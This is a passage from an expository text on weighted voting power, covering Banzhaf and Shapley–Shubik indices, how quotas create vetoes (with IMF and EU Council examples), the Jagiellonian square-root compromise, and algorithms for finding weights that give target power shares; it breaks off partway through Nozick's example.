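In a large body with equal numbers of one-vote and two-vote members and an 85% quota, nearly all winning coalitions only just reach the quota, and nearly all have the same make-up: 90% of the two-vote members and 75% of the one-vote members. The odds that a two-vote member is present, 9 to 1, are the square of the odds for a one-vote member, 3 to 1. The two-vote member's 90% is 40 points above one half and the one-vote member's 75% is 25 points above, so the ratio of their power is 40 to 25, or 1.6.

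A member cannot be in more than 100% of winning coalitions, so as the quota rises, a second vote adds less relative to the first. The two-vote member's excess over 50% is about 1.92 times the one-vote member's at a quota of two-thirds, 1.81 times at three-quarters, and equal to it under unanimity. The excess is proportional to votes only near a quota of one half, where both members are in close to 50% of winning coalitions. At higher quotas, the gap between this ratio and the 2:1 ratio of votes does not depend on the size of the body, so adding members does not remove it.

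Even at a quota of one half, Banzhaf power can be far from weight if the members' sizes are very unequal. Kurz (2018) constructs a family of such bodies in *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index*. One has 23 members with 242 votes each and 2,662 members with one vote each. No member has as much as 3% of the votes, and the one-vote members together hold 32%. If those 2,662 members vote by coin toss, their yes votes will nearly always be within 80 of an even split, which is much less than the weight of a single large member. The majority among the 23 large members therefore decides nearly every vote, and the small members together have less than 0.01% of the normalised Banzhaf power. Lindner and Machover's theorem excludes such cases because it fixes the list of possible weights in advance, so the large members cannot keep growing relative to the small ones.

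Kurz conjectures that at a quota of one half the gap is at most a constant times the largest vote share times the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. Calculations for bodies of up to 1,000 members with two different weights are consistent with this, but nobody has proved it. Until someone does, a designer who uses the Banzhaf index should calculate the index directly and not rely on a limit theorem, especially for quotas well above one half.

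### How large the gap can be

Neyman's theorem gives no figure for how small is small enough. In *Approximating Power by Weights*, Kurz looks for explicit limits. If $w_i$ is a member's share of the votes, $p_i$ its share of the power, $\Delta$ the largest vote share and $q$ the quota as a fraction of all votes, he wants a constant $c$ such that

$$\sum_i |p_i - w_i| \;\le\; \frac{c\,\Delta}{\min\{q,\,1-q\}}$$

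Whether such a constant exists depends on the index:

| Index | Constant $c$ | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 2 | Proved |
| Indices whose values can themselves serve as weights for the same rule | 4 | Proved |
| Shapley–Shubik | 5 | Conjectured |
| Banzhaf | None | Counterexamples at one half and at other quotas |

The second row includes the minimum sum representation index, which is built from the smallest whole-number weights that reproduce the rule. Most designers would want the Shapley–Shubik row, which is still a conjecture. Kurz checked it for every weighted rule with up to nine members, including 993,061,482 rules with exactly nine, using the smallest whole-number weights for each. A constant of 0.78 was enough in all these cases, though it would approach 1 in the worst family of rules he knows. He gets 5 by adding 4 to that 1, because using other weights for the same rule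 could raise the constant by up to 4.

The bound is useful for a company with a thousand shareholders, none of whom owns more than 0.2%. Under simple majority, the nucleolus differs from the shareholdings by at most 0.8 percentage points in total across all shareholders. If the conjecture is right, the limit for Shapley–Shubik is 2 points. At a quota of 85%, these limits rise to 2.7 and 6.7 points. The designer can calculate them from the quota and the largest holding alone.

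The same bound is too loose to be useful for a council whose largest member has 19% of the votes, roughly Germany's share of the European Union's population. At a quota of 65%, the limit is 109 points for the nucleolus and 271 for Shapley–Shubik. Two distributions can never differ by more than 200 points, so the bound for Shapley–Shubik excludes nothing. The real gap may still be small, but the designer has to calculate it, which is easy for a council of that size.

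A better proof could lower the constants but could not help the council, because different weights can produce the same rule. The company in *Approximating Power by Weights*, with holdings of 35%, 34%, 17% and 14%, has the same winning coalitions as one with three holdings of a third and one of nothing. Any index must therefore give both companies the same power shares. Since the two lists of holdings differ by 32.67 points in total, at least one of them must be 16.3 points or more from those shares. Kurz generalizes this argument to prove that no index can have a bound of a smaller order than his.

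### Quotas that create a veto

A member has a veto if all the others together fall short of the quota. With vote shares $w_i$ and a quota $q$, both as fractions of the total, this happens when

$$w_i > 1 - q$$

In the committee with 4, 2 and 1 votes, A gains a veto at a quota of 4, B at 6 and C at 7. A quota that seems neutral may therefore give one member a veto. When Petróczy and Csató varied the EU's population threshold, they stopped at 80%, partly because Germany alone could block proposals at 82% or higher.

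The best-known example is the International Monetary Fund. Its highest body, the Board of Governors, has one governor for each of the 191 member countries. The Fund calls a country's financial contribution its "quota", but here the word still means the votes needed to pass a decision. According to the IMF, each country has basic votes, which together make up 5.502% of all votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 SDR it contributes (the SDR is the Fund's unit of account). The quota is 50%, 70% or 85%, depending on the importance of the decision.

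The United States had 831,394 votes in March 2025, about 16.5% of the total, according to *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025). At the highest quota, 85%, blocking a decision takes more than 15%, so the United States has a veto. Japan is next with 6.1%. Other countries can still block a decision jointly, as Japan, China and Germany could with their combined 17.5%. At a 70% quota, blocking takes more than 30%, and even the United States, Japan and China together have only 28.7%. The United States would lose its veto if the highest quota fell from 85% to 83%.

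The table shows some of the March 2025 votes and the power shares that Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues calculated with the Felsenthal index.

| Country | Votes | Share of votes | Felsenthal index, 50% quota | 70% quota | 85% quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 831,394 | 16.5% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| Japan | 309,657 | 6.1% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| China | 306,281 | 6.1% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
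| Germany | 267,796 | 5.3% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| France, United Kingdom (each) | 203,003 | 4.0% | 10.8% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| Spain | 96,807 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| Thailand | 33,571 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

At an 85% quota, the index gives Thailand as much power as the United States, which has 25 times Thailand's votes and the only veto. Felsenthal assumed that only the winning coalitions with the fewest members will form, and that their members share power equally. Such a coalition needs 9 countries at a 50% quota, 20 at 70% and 44 at 85%. Every 44-member coalition that reaches 85% includes both the United States and Thailand, so each gets 1/44 of the power. But a larger coalition could replace Thailand with several smaller countries, while no coalition can reach 85% without the United States. The index may suit a contest for government posts, where winners want few partners,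 but it is the wrong measure for judging a veto.

Coleman's power to block is more informative here. The United States could block every proposal that would otherwise pass at 85%, and no other country could do that. The Shapley–Shubik index, which measures shares of power, does not reveal this veto. If the other countries are treated as very small and everyone shares the same probability of voting yes, the others' yes votes are equally likely to be any total from 0 to 83.5%. At the 50% quota, the United States decides the vote if that total is between 33.5% and 50%, which happens about 20% of the time (16.5/83.5). At 85%, the total must be between 68.5% and 83.5%, which happens about 18% of the time. The higher quota slightly lowers the American share of power because it also makes every other country harder to do without.

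A country with a veto can also use it to keep the veto. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) points out that countries' contributions, and hence their votes, cannot change without American support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014), the Board of Governors agreed in December 2010 on a reform that would give more weight to countries such as Brazil, China and Mexico. Key parts needed acceptance by three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes, and took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress had approved them. The American share was 16.53% in April 2017, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017), and it has hardly moved since. In *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, Nordquist and Christoph (2024) expect no large shift before the review of contributions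 in 2028. They say the main political obstacle is American and Japanese reluctance to give China a bigger role.

### What a high quota costs

Raising the quota makes it harder for a body to act. In the committee of three, decisiveness, the share of coalitions that win, falls from 50% at a quota of 4 to 12.5% at 7. Coleman proposed this measure and called it the power of a collectivity to act.

The loss grows with the number of members. Suppose each member has one vote and the quota is two-thirds. In a body of 9, six votes are needed and 25% of coalitions win. The figure falls to 6% in a body of 27 and about 0.2% in a body of 81. If members vote yes or no at random, the share of yes votes in a large body is rarely far from half, so a two-thirds quota is much harder to reach with 81 members than with 9. By this measure, a union that adds members without changing its quota will lose much of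 its ability to decide.

These figures exaggerate how hard it is to pass a proposal in practice. If members share a random probability of voting yes, size matters little: the body of 9 passes 40% of proposals, the body of 27 passes 36% and the body of 81 passes 34%. In the IMF, fewer than one in a thousand of all possible coalitions reach 85% of the votes, yet its governors have approved major reforms, because governments negotiate a proposal before they vote on it. Decisiveness is therefore better for comparing rules for the same body than for predicting how often that body will approve proposals.

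More decisiveness is not always better. Petróczy and Csató note that when countries can form winning coalitions in many different ways, decisions may be less stable, because a new majority can more easily undo what the last one did. Barberà and Jackson's welfare formula also gives a high quota when the opponents of change have more at stake than its supporters. A designer who chooses a high quota for such a reason can measure the loss of decisiveness by comparing it before and after the change. A high quota is harder to defend when the members simply inherited it from a time when there were fewer of them.

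### The Jagiellonian compromise

A suitable quota makes each member's Banzhaf power almost exactly proportional to its weight. Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków found this quota in 2004 while looking for a voting rule for the Council of the European Union. They gave each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population, so that its votes matched the power it should have under the square-root rule, and then varied the quota.

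Słomczyński and Życzkowski, in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, plot the ratio of each country's normalised Banzhaf power to its share of the votes. With 25 member states, all 25 curves cross at almost the same point, a quota of 62%. For 27 members the best quota is about 61.4%. At that quota, Germany has 9.55% of the votes and 9.54% of the power, Poland has 6.49% and 6.50%, and Malta has 0.66% of both. No country's share of the power differs from its share of the votes by more than 0.01 percentage points. A hundred randomly generated populations gave the same result, although the best quota fell from an average of 66.0% with 10 members to 61.4% with 26. The press called their proposal the Jagiellonian compromise.

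The crossing point has a simple explanation. Under coin-flip voting, the yes votes in a large council follow a bell curve centred on half of all votes, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is again a member's share of the votes. A member's Banzhaf index is the area under the curve of the *other* members' votes across its window. If that area were just the window's width multiplied by the same height for everyone, power would be exactly proportional to votes.

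Two things upset this for large members. Their windows are wide enough for the curve to bend noticeably inside them, and without their own votes the others' total varies less. The effects work in opposite directions, but the reduced variation is the stronger one. It favours large members when the quota is near one half, and small members when the quota is far above it. Both effects disappear one standard deviation above the middle, where the bell curve stops bending downwards and starts bending upwards. The best quota is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2} + \sigma$. When the votes are proportional to the square roots of the populations $N_i$, this becomes the formula of Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*:

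$$q^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i N_i}}{\sum_i \sqrt{N_i}}\right)$$

The argument uses the square roots only in the last step, so a quota of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \sigma$ should also work for other lists of weights, as long as the council has many members and none has a much larger weight than the rest.

The formula also shows that the compromise stays as decisive when the council grows. A bell-shaped quantity has a 15.9% chance of exceeding its average by more than one standard deviation, whatever the number of members, and the quota falls towards 50% just fast enough to keep the chance of passing a proposal at that level. This is an advantage over a fixed quota such as two-thirds.

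Populations change every year, and a quota that changed with them would be awkward to write into a treaty. Życzkowski and Słomczyński therefore average the formula over all possible distributions of population among $M$ states and get

$$q \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi M}}$$

For 27 states this gives 60.9%, compared with 61.6% from the full formula using 2010 populations. The quota then needs to change only when a state joins or leaves.

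A bell curve approximates small councils poorly. Życzkowski and Słomczyński describe a union with one state of 80 million people and eight of 10 million, where the large state's delegate should have $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83, times the power of each of the others. The full formula gives a quota of 68.5%, but the large state then has only 2.56 times the power of a small one. At a quota of 62%, it has 3.67 times as much. No quota gives exactly 2.83, so in a council this small the quota alone cannot match power to votes. In larger councils, rounding can also cause a mismatch. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) finds that the best quota can depend strongly on how the square roots are rounded, so the designer should calculate it from the rounded votes that members will actually cast.

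The method also depends on the Banzhaf index. Życzkowski and Słomczyński report that the gap between Shapley–Shubik power and votes has no such minimum. This fits Neyman's theorem, under which no quota in the middle range is special. Someone who follows the linear Shapley rule therefore cannot expect the quota to make power match population and has to adjust the weights.

*Invariably Suboptimal* (2008) recounts that about 50 scientists endorsed the proposal in a 2004 open letter to the EU's governments, and that Poland brought it without success to the 2007 Brussels summit under the slogan "The square root or death". Several international associations use square-root votes, including the International Federation of Operational Research Societies and the World Federalist Movement.

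Whether the special quota is worth having depends on why the council wants more than a simple majority. The quota sits one standard deviation above the centre of a bell curve, where the curve is 61% as high as in the middle, so citizens have less chance of deciding the outcome. With the 27-state weights, a simple majority would give a German citizen about 6% more influence than a Maltese one. But compared with the compromise, it would raise the Maltese citizen's chance of deciding the outcome by about 65% and the German's by about 75%. Życzkowski and Słomczyński themselves cite a proof that, with square-root votes, a quota of 50% gives citizens the greatest total voting power and leaves the fewest of them disagreeing with the decision. Equal influence alone is therefore a weak reason to go above one half. The compromise makes more sense for governments that already insist on a qualified majority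 for political reasons, usually between 55% and 75%, and need a principled way to choose a figure in that range.

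## Searching for weights that give the wanted power

The designer now has an index and a target, and perhaps a quota, but still needs the votes. Let $d_i$ be the share of power that member $i$ should have, and $P_i(v)$ the share it has under the voting rule $v$. The inverse problem is to find the rule with the smallest total error:

$$\min_v \sum_i \lvert P_i(v) - d_i \rvert$$

The wanted and actual shares of power each add up to 100%, so the excess held by some members equals the shortfall of the others. Half of the total error is therefore the share of power held by the wrong members.

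Under the linear Shapley rule, the total error also measures unfairness between citizens. If constituency $i$ has a fraction $n_i$ of the population, each of its citizens has $P_i/n_i$ times an equal share of influence. The excess or shortfall across all its citizens adds up to $n_i \lvert P_i/n_i - 1\rvert = \lvert P_i - n_i\rvert$, which is the gap in the formula. Under the square-root rule, the total error no longer measures this unfairness exactly, so Kurz and Napel also try a version that weights each constituency's gap by the square root of its population. Several of the algorithms below instead use the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared gaps.

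### Four members under simple majority

The four constituencies of Kurz and colleagues, labelled A, B, C and D here, have 42%, 25%, 24% and 9% of the population. Voting weights in these proportions give a total error of 31.3 points, while weights of 40, 25, 25 and 10 give an error of 2 points. The error falls because A and D's combined share of the votes drops from 51% to exactly half, which is not enough to pass a proposal. It cannot fall to zero, because with four members every Shapley–Shubik share is a multiple of one-twelfth.

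One can check by hand that no simple-majority rule does better. With the members listed from heaviest to lightest, A decides alone if it outweighs the other three together. If A's weight equals their combined weight, A needs the support of one other member with votes. This case gives three rules, depending on whether one, two or three of the others have votes.

If A has fewer votes than the other three together, any three members can win and nobody can win alone, so the rules differ only in which pairs win. When A and D outweigh B and C, A wins with any partner. When B and C outweigh A and D, any two of A, B and C win and D is null. When the two pairs tie, neither wins, which leaves three possibilities: A wins with either B or C, only A and B win, or no pair wins. That makes nine rules in all. The table gives the simplest weights for each and its error against two targets.

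| Weights | Votes needed | Shapley–Shubik shares (%) | Error for 42, 25, 24, 9 | Error for 49, 33, 9, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 1 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 116.0 | 102.0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 of 2 | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 66.0 | 36.0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2 of 3 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3, 0 | 35.3 | 49.3 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 3 of 4 | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7, 0 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 of 4 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 34.0 | 64.0 |
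| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3 of 5 | 50, 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 31.3 | 32.7 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 4 of 6 | 33.3, 33.3, 16.7, 16.7 | 32.0 | 31.3 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4 of 6 | 75, 8.3, 8.3, 8.3 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 5 of 8 | 41.7, 25, 25, 8.3 | 2.0 | 32.0 |

One rule happens to come very close to the first target, and the other eight miss it by more than 30 points. All nine miss the second target by more than 30 points. The closest is 2, 2, 1, 1, with an error of 31.3. Kurz and colleagues name 3, 2, 2, 1, but its error is 32.0. Three rules have errors within 1.4 points of each other for this target, so total error is a weak reason to prefer one of them. The designer could reject 3, 2, 2, 1 because it gives C three times the power of D, although both should have 9%.

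Letting the quota vary helps much more than choosing better among the nine. The rule [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] gives 58.3%, 25%, 8.3% and 8.3%, an error of 18.7 points. *On the Inverse Power Index Problem* (Kurz, 2012) lists the 11 distributions of Shapley–Shubik power that four members can have when any quota is allowed. The one closest to this target comes from [5; 2, 2, 1, 1], which gives 41.7% to each large member and 8.3% to each small one, an error of 17.3 points.

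The better match to the wanted power makes the body less able to act, because fewer coalitions can win. Of the 16 coalitions, six win under the best simple-majority rule, five under [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] and three under [5; 2, 2, 1, 1], which gives each large member a veto.

### Correcting the weights step by step

With more members, a designer needs a computer and a method. The obvious method is to use the target as the first set of weights, calculate the resulting power, and then scale each member's weight up or down in proportion to its error:

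$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i \cdot \frac{d_i}{P_i(w)}$$

According to Kurz and Napel, Laruelle and Widgrén published the first algorithm of this kind in 1998. In the example with populations of 42, 25, 24 and 9, A has 50% of the power but should have 42%, so its weight falls to 35.3. B and C have too little power, so their weights rise to 37.5 and 34.6. D has nearly twice the power it should have, so its weight falls to 4.9. Any two of A, B and C now have a majority, which leaves D with no power. The error has risen from 31.3 to 35.3 points, and the method must stop because the next step would divide by D's power of zero.

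Moving a single point from D to B, to give weights of 42, 26, 24 and 8, would have produced the right answer. But the wanted rule requires A and D together to tie exactly with B and C, and a method that multiplies weights by fractions will almost never produce an exact tie. *Evaluation and Improvement of Laruelle-Widgrén Inverse Banzhaf Approximation* (de Nijs and Wilmer, 2012) maps this problem for three members. At a quota of one half, a normalised Banzhaf distribution of 60%, 20% and 20% arises only when the first member has exactly half the votes. At other quotas, a whole range of weights can produce it.

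So the difficulty may disappear if the designer is allowed to change the quota. With the four populations as weights and a quota of 52, A and D together fall one vote short, while B, C and D together still pass. This gives an error of 2 points without a search for weights.

De Nijs and Wilmer found that the method often fails to improve on its starting weights and can drift further from the target after a few tens of rounds. They tried other starting points, such as weights halfway between the target and an equal split. Their changes reduced the error by a factor of up to 6.5. In the four-member example, however, the halfway start leads to the same division by zero.

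de Keijzer, Klos and Zhang (2012), in *Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally*, describe two later versions. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings work with the Shapley–Shubik index, which they estimate by sampling. They shift a little weight at a time from members with too much power to members with too little, and they prove that their updates never make a member's share worse. Aziz, Paterson and Leech work with the Banzhaf index. They fit a curve to the relation between weights and power, read the next weights off the curve, and round them to whole numbers so that a generating function can calculate the index exactly.

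A method that accepts only improvements can still get stuck. If the target 49, 33, 9 and 9 is also used as the weights, A wins with any partner, and the error is 32.7 points. Small changes to the weights affect neither the rule nor the error, unless A reaches half of the votes, which raises the error to 52 points or more. The best rule needs A and B to have equal weights, so A would have to give up eight points to B. The error stays at 32.7 points until the two are exactly equal, when it drops to 31.3, so a search for gradual improvement gets no signal to move in that direction.

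Such traps matter less as the number of members grows, because each jump in power becomes smaller. Leech argued that in a large body power depends almost smoothly on the weights, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies and some list of weights should give the wanted power. Kurz is somewhat cautious about this argument, since power is never truly a smooth function of the weights. A designer can run the search from many starting points and keep the best result, which makes a bad outcome less likely but doesn't show how much better the best possible rule would be.

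### Listing every rule

The only way to know that a result is the best possible is to rule out all the others. For small bodies, a computer can list every weighted rule, as the table did for four members and one quota. Kurz gives the number of different rules across all quotas, counting rules as the same if they differ only in which member has which position:

| Members | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
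|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rules | 8 | 25 | 117 | 1,111 | 29,373 | 2,730,164 | about 990 million |

To build the list, Kurz's program represents each rule by its smallest winning coalitions, which it adds one at a time. After each addition, it looks for weights and a quota $q$ such that every coalition recorded as winning has at least $q$ votes and every coalition already known to lose has at most $q-1$. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. If no such weights exist, adding more coalitions cannot make them exist, so the program drops every longer set of coalitions that starts the same way. In Kurz's example with seven members, one such test eliminates at least seven candidates.

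A designer needs to make the list only once. If it includes each rule's power shares, the designer can search it for the best match to any new target. If the law fixes the quota, a second linear program can check which rules are possible at that quota.

The number of rules grows too quickly for this to go much further. When Kurz wrote, nobody had counted the rules for ten members. De Keijzer and colleagues describe an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as $2^{n^2}$, and they prove that no method of listing all the rules can be much faster, because the list is so long. Their algorithm can stop at any time and report the best rule so far, but if it stops early, it hasn't proved that this rule is the best.

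### Integer programming

Kurz also showed how to get an exact answer without listing every possibility. For each coalition $U$, let the variable $x_U$ be 1 if $U$ wins and 0 if it loses. Adding a member must never turn a winning coalition into a losing one, so $x_U \le x_{U \cup \{i\}}$. Replacing $v(U)$ with $x_U$ turns the earlier formula for the Shapley–Shubik index into a weighted sum of these variables.

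Two more conditions ensure that the rule comes from weights. Here $w(U)$ is the total weight of $U$, and $M$ is a number larger than any total the weights can reach:

$$w(U) \ge q - M(1 - x_U), \qquad w(U) \le q - 1 + M x_U$$

If $x_U = 1$, the first condition requires $U$ to reach the quota and the second is always true. If $x_U = 0$, the first is always true and the second requires $U$ to fall short of the quota. The total error can also be written with linear conditions, so standard software for integer linear programs can minimise it. The normalised Banzhaf index is a ratio, which doesn't fit this form. Kurz therefore uses the software to check whether any rule has an error of at most $\alpha$, and halves the range of possible values of $\alpha$ after each check.

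With $n$ members there are $2^n$ coalitions and therefore $2^n$ variables. Kurz tested the method on the largest countries of the European Union, aiming for Shapley–Shubik power proportional to the square roots of their populations. Finding the best weighted rule took 50 seconds for nine countries, 29 minutes for ten and 69 hours for eleven. The software is slow because its early estimates of the smallest possible error are close to zero, so it must examine most candidates in detail before discarding them.

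For eleven countries the best rule is

$$[339;\ 96, 82, 81, 80, 71, 65, 51, 44, 38, 36, 36]$$

Its total error is 0.36 points. But the weights add up to 680, so the quota is just under half and opposing camps could both win. If a rule has whole-number weights with total $W$ and quota $q$, the same weights with a quota of $W - q + 1$ give every member the same Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf shares. Raising the quota to 342 therefore keeps the total error at 0.36 points and prevents opposing camps from both winning.

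### An algorithm with a guarantee

For larger bodies, *The Inverse Shapley Value Problem* (De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2018) gave the first fast algorithm that provably gets close to the target. It replaces each member's power with a correlation between the member's vote and the outcome. If a yes vote or a passed proposal counts as $+1$ and a no vote or a failed proposal as $-1$, the average product of vote and outcome measures how much more often the two agree than disagree. When all coalitions are equally likely, this average is the member's absolute Banzhaf index.

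For the Shapley–Shubik index, the probability that a coalition has size $k$, from 1 to $n-1$, must be proportional to $1/k + 1/(n-k)$, which favours very small and very large coalitions. Each member's index is then a fixed multiple of its correlation plus a constant that is the same for all members.

In the four-member rule with weights 2, 1, 1 and 1, the sizes one, two and three have probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. A's correlation is 7/11 and each other member's is 3/11. Multiplying by 11/12 and subtracting 1/12 gives 1/2 for A and 1/6 for each of the others, as in the table.

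The algorithm then has three steps:

1. It turns the target shares into target correlations. This takes two further numbers, the average outcome and the average correlation, which depend on the unknown rule. The algorithm has to try many values for them.
2. It starts with all weights at zero and gives each coalition a score, which is the weighted sum of the votes minus a threshold, cut off at $+1$ and $-1$. It estimates by sampling how strongly each member's vote correlates with this score. If a member's correlation is too low or too high, it raises or lowers that member's weight by a small fixed amount, and it treats the threshold in the same way. If the allowed mismatch is $\xi$, this takes at most $64/\xi^2$ rounds.
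3. It turns the score into a voting rule, under which a coalition wins if its score is not negative.

The second step resembles the methods that adjust the weights directly, but it doesn't get stuck as they do, because the score changes gradually with the weights, whereas a winning coalition becomes a losing one all at once. The third step could undo this if many coalitions had scores close to zero. Most of the proof shows that few do, provided the quota lies between $\eta/2$ and $1-\eta/2$ of the total weight for some small constant $\eta$. De and colleagues suggest $\eta = 1/1000$, which allows any quota from 0.05% to 99.95%.

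The guarantee applies only if some rule with such a quota comes extremely close to the target. In that case, the algorithm finds, with high probability, a rule whose power shares are within any chosen Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of the close rule's. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the running time grows only as a power of the number of members $n$, but it grows exponentially as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If a suitable rule exists with whole-number weights that are not too large, the algorithm achieves an accuracy of $n^{-1/8}$ in moderate time.

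That accuracy is too low to help a council. For 27 members, $n^{-1/8}$ is 0.66, or 0.33 after correcting for De and colleagues' definition of the index, which doubles the usual values. With the population figures Kurz uses for 27 EU countries, a distribution proportional to population is only 0.24 away from one that gives every country equal power, so one vote per country would satisfy the guarantee. The result shows that the problem is tractable in principle for large $n$, but De and colleagues did not publish an implementation.

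### Why an exact method cannot be fast for every body

The guarantee covers only approximate answers. *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* (Diakonikolas and Pavlou, 2019) studies the exact problem for semivalues, the power indices that average a member's pivotal positions using weights that depend only on coalition size. Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik are both semivalues. Given a list of power values and a quota fixed as a share of the total weight, the task is to find voting weights that give exactly those values, or to report that none exist.

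They prove that this problem is outside the polynomial hierarchy unless the hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy starts with the problems that computers can solve quickly, then adds those whose solutions they can check quickly (NP), and builds further levels on top. Most specialists believe that it doesn't collapse, meaning that the levels never run out. If they are right, the exact inverse problem is harder than anything in NP, so no fast method can solve every case.

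The proof assumes that a fast method exists. One could use it to check whether given weights have given power values, and use that check to find the largest value of a weighted sum of power values over a certain family of rules. One could then, from that value, work out how many ways a set of numbers can split into two halves with equal totals. Counting those splits is #P-hard, like computing the power indices themselves.

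One step of the proof shows that if two weighted rules have the same quota and each member has the same power under both, they are the same rule. This is why the nine simple-majority rules in the table have nine different lists of shares. When the quota can vary, the 25 rules for four members have only 11 different lists.

The theorem concerns how the work grows in the worst cases as the number of members increases and their weights have more digits, so the exact methods above can still handle small councils. It also doesn't rule out approximate methods. *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for the Inverse Semivalue Problem* (Diakonikolas, Pavlou and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler one that also works for other semivalues.

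Like De and colleagues, they replace the voting rule by a score cut off at $+1$ and $-1$. They then define a function of the weights whose slope in each member's direction is the gap between that member's present correlation and its target. The function is convex (bowl-shaped), so every local minimum is a global one. The algorithm moves downhill until the slopes are nearly zero, at which point the correlations nearly match their targets. For indices other than Banzhaf, the function can be very steep in the direction in which all the weights rise together. The algorithm searches that direction separately and moves downhill in the others. The running time for a given accuracy grows roughly as $n^2$.

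The last step, turning the score back into a voting rule, has a proven error limit only for the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices. In the experiments, this step did little harm. On a laptop, 20,000 rounds for a body of 390 members took about 8 seconds for Banzhaf and 86 seconds for Shapley–Shubik. Another experiment tested how well the method could reproduce the absolute Banzhaf indices of real bodies, given only those indices. The Euclidean error was 0.007 for the 27-member Council of the European Union, 0.008 for the US Electoral College and 0.016 for the 189-member International Monetary Fund.

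These errors were measured on targets taken from known rules, so a perfect match always existed, which may not be true of a designer's target. The sampling used to measure them had a tolerance of about 0.01 for the two smaller bodies, so their true errors could be somewhat larger or smaller than reported. For the Fund, an error of 0.016 spread evenly over all members would be about 0.12 percentage points each, which is negligible for the United States but not for a member with a tiny share of the votes.

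### Choosing a method for the size of the body

Kurz and Napel tested how much a search improves on using the target as the weights. For up to seven members they took every target whose shares are all whole percentages, and for larger bodies a random sample of 10,000. They compared the smallest Banzhaf error they could find with the errors from two shortcuts that skip the search, one with a quota of one half and the other with Słomczyński and Życzkowski's quota, which is one standard deviation above one half. The table gives the median total error in percentage points.

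| Members | Best rule found | Target as weights, quota of one half | Target as weights, Słomczyński and Życzkowski's quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.0 | 56.0 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 34.7 | 28.0 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 11.4 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

With three members, even the best rule is usually far from the target. With ten or more, a nearly perfect rule usually exists, but the shortcuts give rules much further from the target. The shortcuts' errors are larger here than most councils would see, because many of the targets give one member a very large share. For the 27-member Council of 2011, with square-root targets, the total error was 1.8 points at a quota of one half and 0.06 points at the special quota.

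For up to eight members, full enumeration is the best choice, as Kurz and colleagues recommend. It takes little time, and no other weights can come closer to the target under the same measure of error. For nine to about eleven members, integer programming can find the best rule, although it may run for days. A designer who doesn't need proof that the rule is the best can use a step-by-step search at this size too.

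For bodies with a dozen to a few dozen members, a search that starts from several sets of weights and calculates the index exactly is usually enough. There are so many possible rules that one normally matches the wanted power very closely. For the 27-member Council, Kurz and Napel found weights with a total error below 0.0001 points in about three hours. The special quota is a good starting point if the designer uses the Banzhaf index and may choose the quota.

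With several hundred members, the time needed to calculate the index is the main limit on the search. For the Fund, a search with thousands of exact calculations is practical with Banzhaf but very slow with Shapley–Shubik. The downhill method of Diakonikolas and colleagues avoids this delay by estimating the index from samples. The designer can use it to get close, then run a few exact calculations to correct the small members' weights. If no member of such a body has a large share of the votes and the index is Shapley–Shubik, Neyman's theorem suggests that the target will work well as the weights.

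It also helps to decide in advance when to stop searching. Kurz and Napel calculated that mistakenly counting 50,000 residents of Germany as living in France would change the square-root target shares for the 27-member Council by a total of 0.006 points. Population figures are seldom more accurate than that, so weights that match the target much more closely are no fairer.

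## What to do when no set of weights fits

For some targets, no set of weights works, so a better search cannot help. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed this out in 1968, in reply to Riker and Shapley's proposals for fair weights. In his example, which Kurz and colleagues retell, an assembly has an odd number of legislators from groups of equal size and one from a smaller group. The legislators from equal groups should have equal votes. Under simple majority, giving the last legislator as many votes as the others gives it as much power as they have, which is too much, while giving it fewer votes leaves it with no power.

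### Nozick's example in numbers

Suppose three groups each have 30% of the population and a fourth has 10%. The linear Shapley rule asks for power shares of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%. If the delegates cast 30, 30, 30 and 10 votes, the outcome depends on the quota as follows:

| Quota | Coalitions that win | Small group's Shapley–Shubik share |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 60 | Any two large groups | 0 |
| 61 to 70 | Any three of the four | 25% |
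| 71 to 90 | All three large groups | 0 |
| 91 to 100 | All four | 25% |

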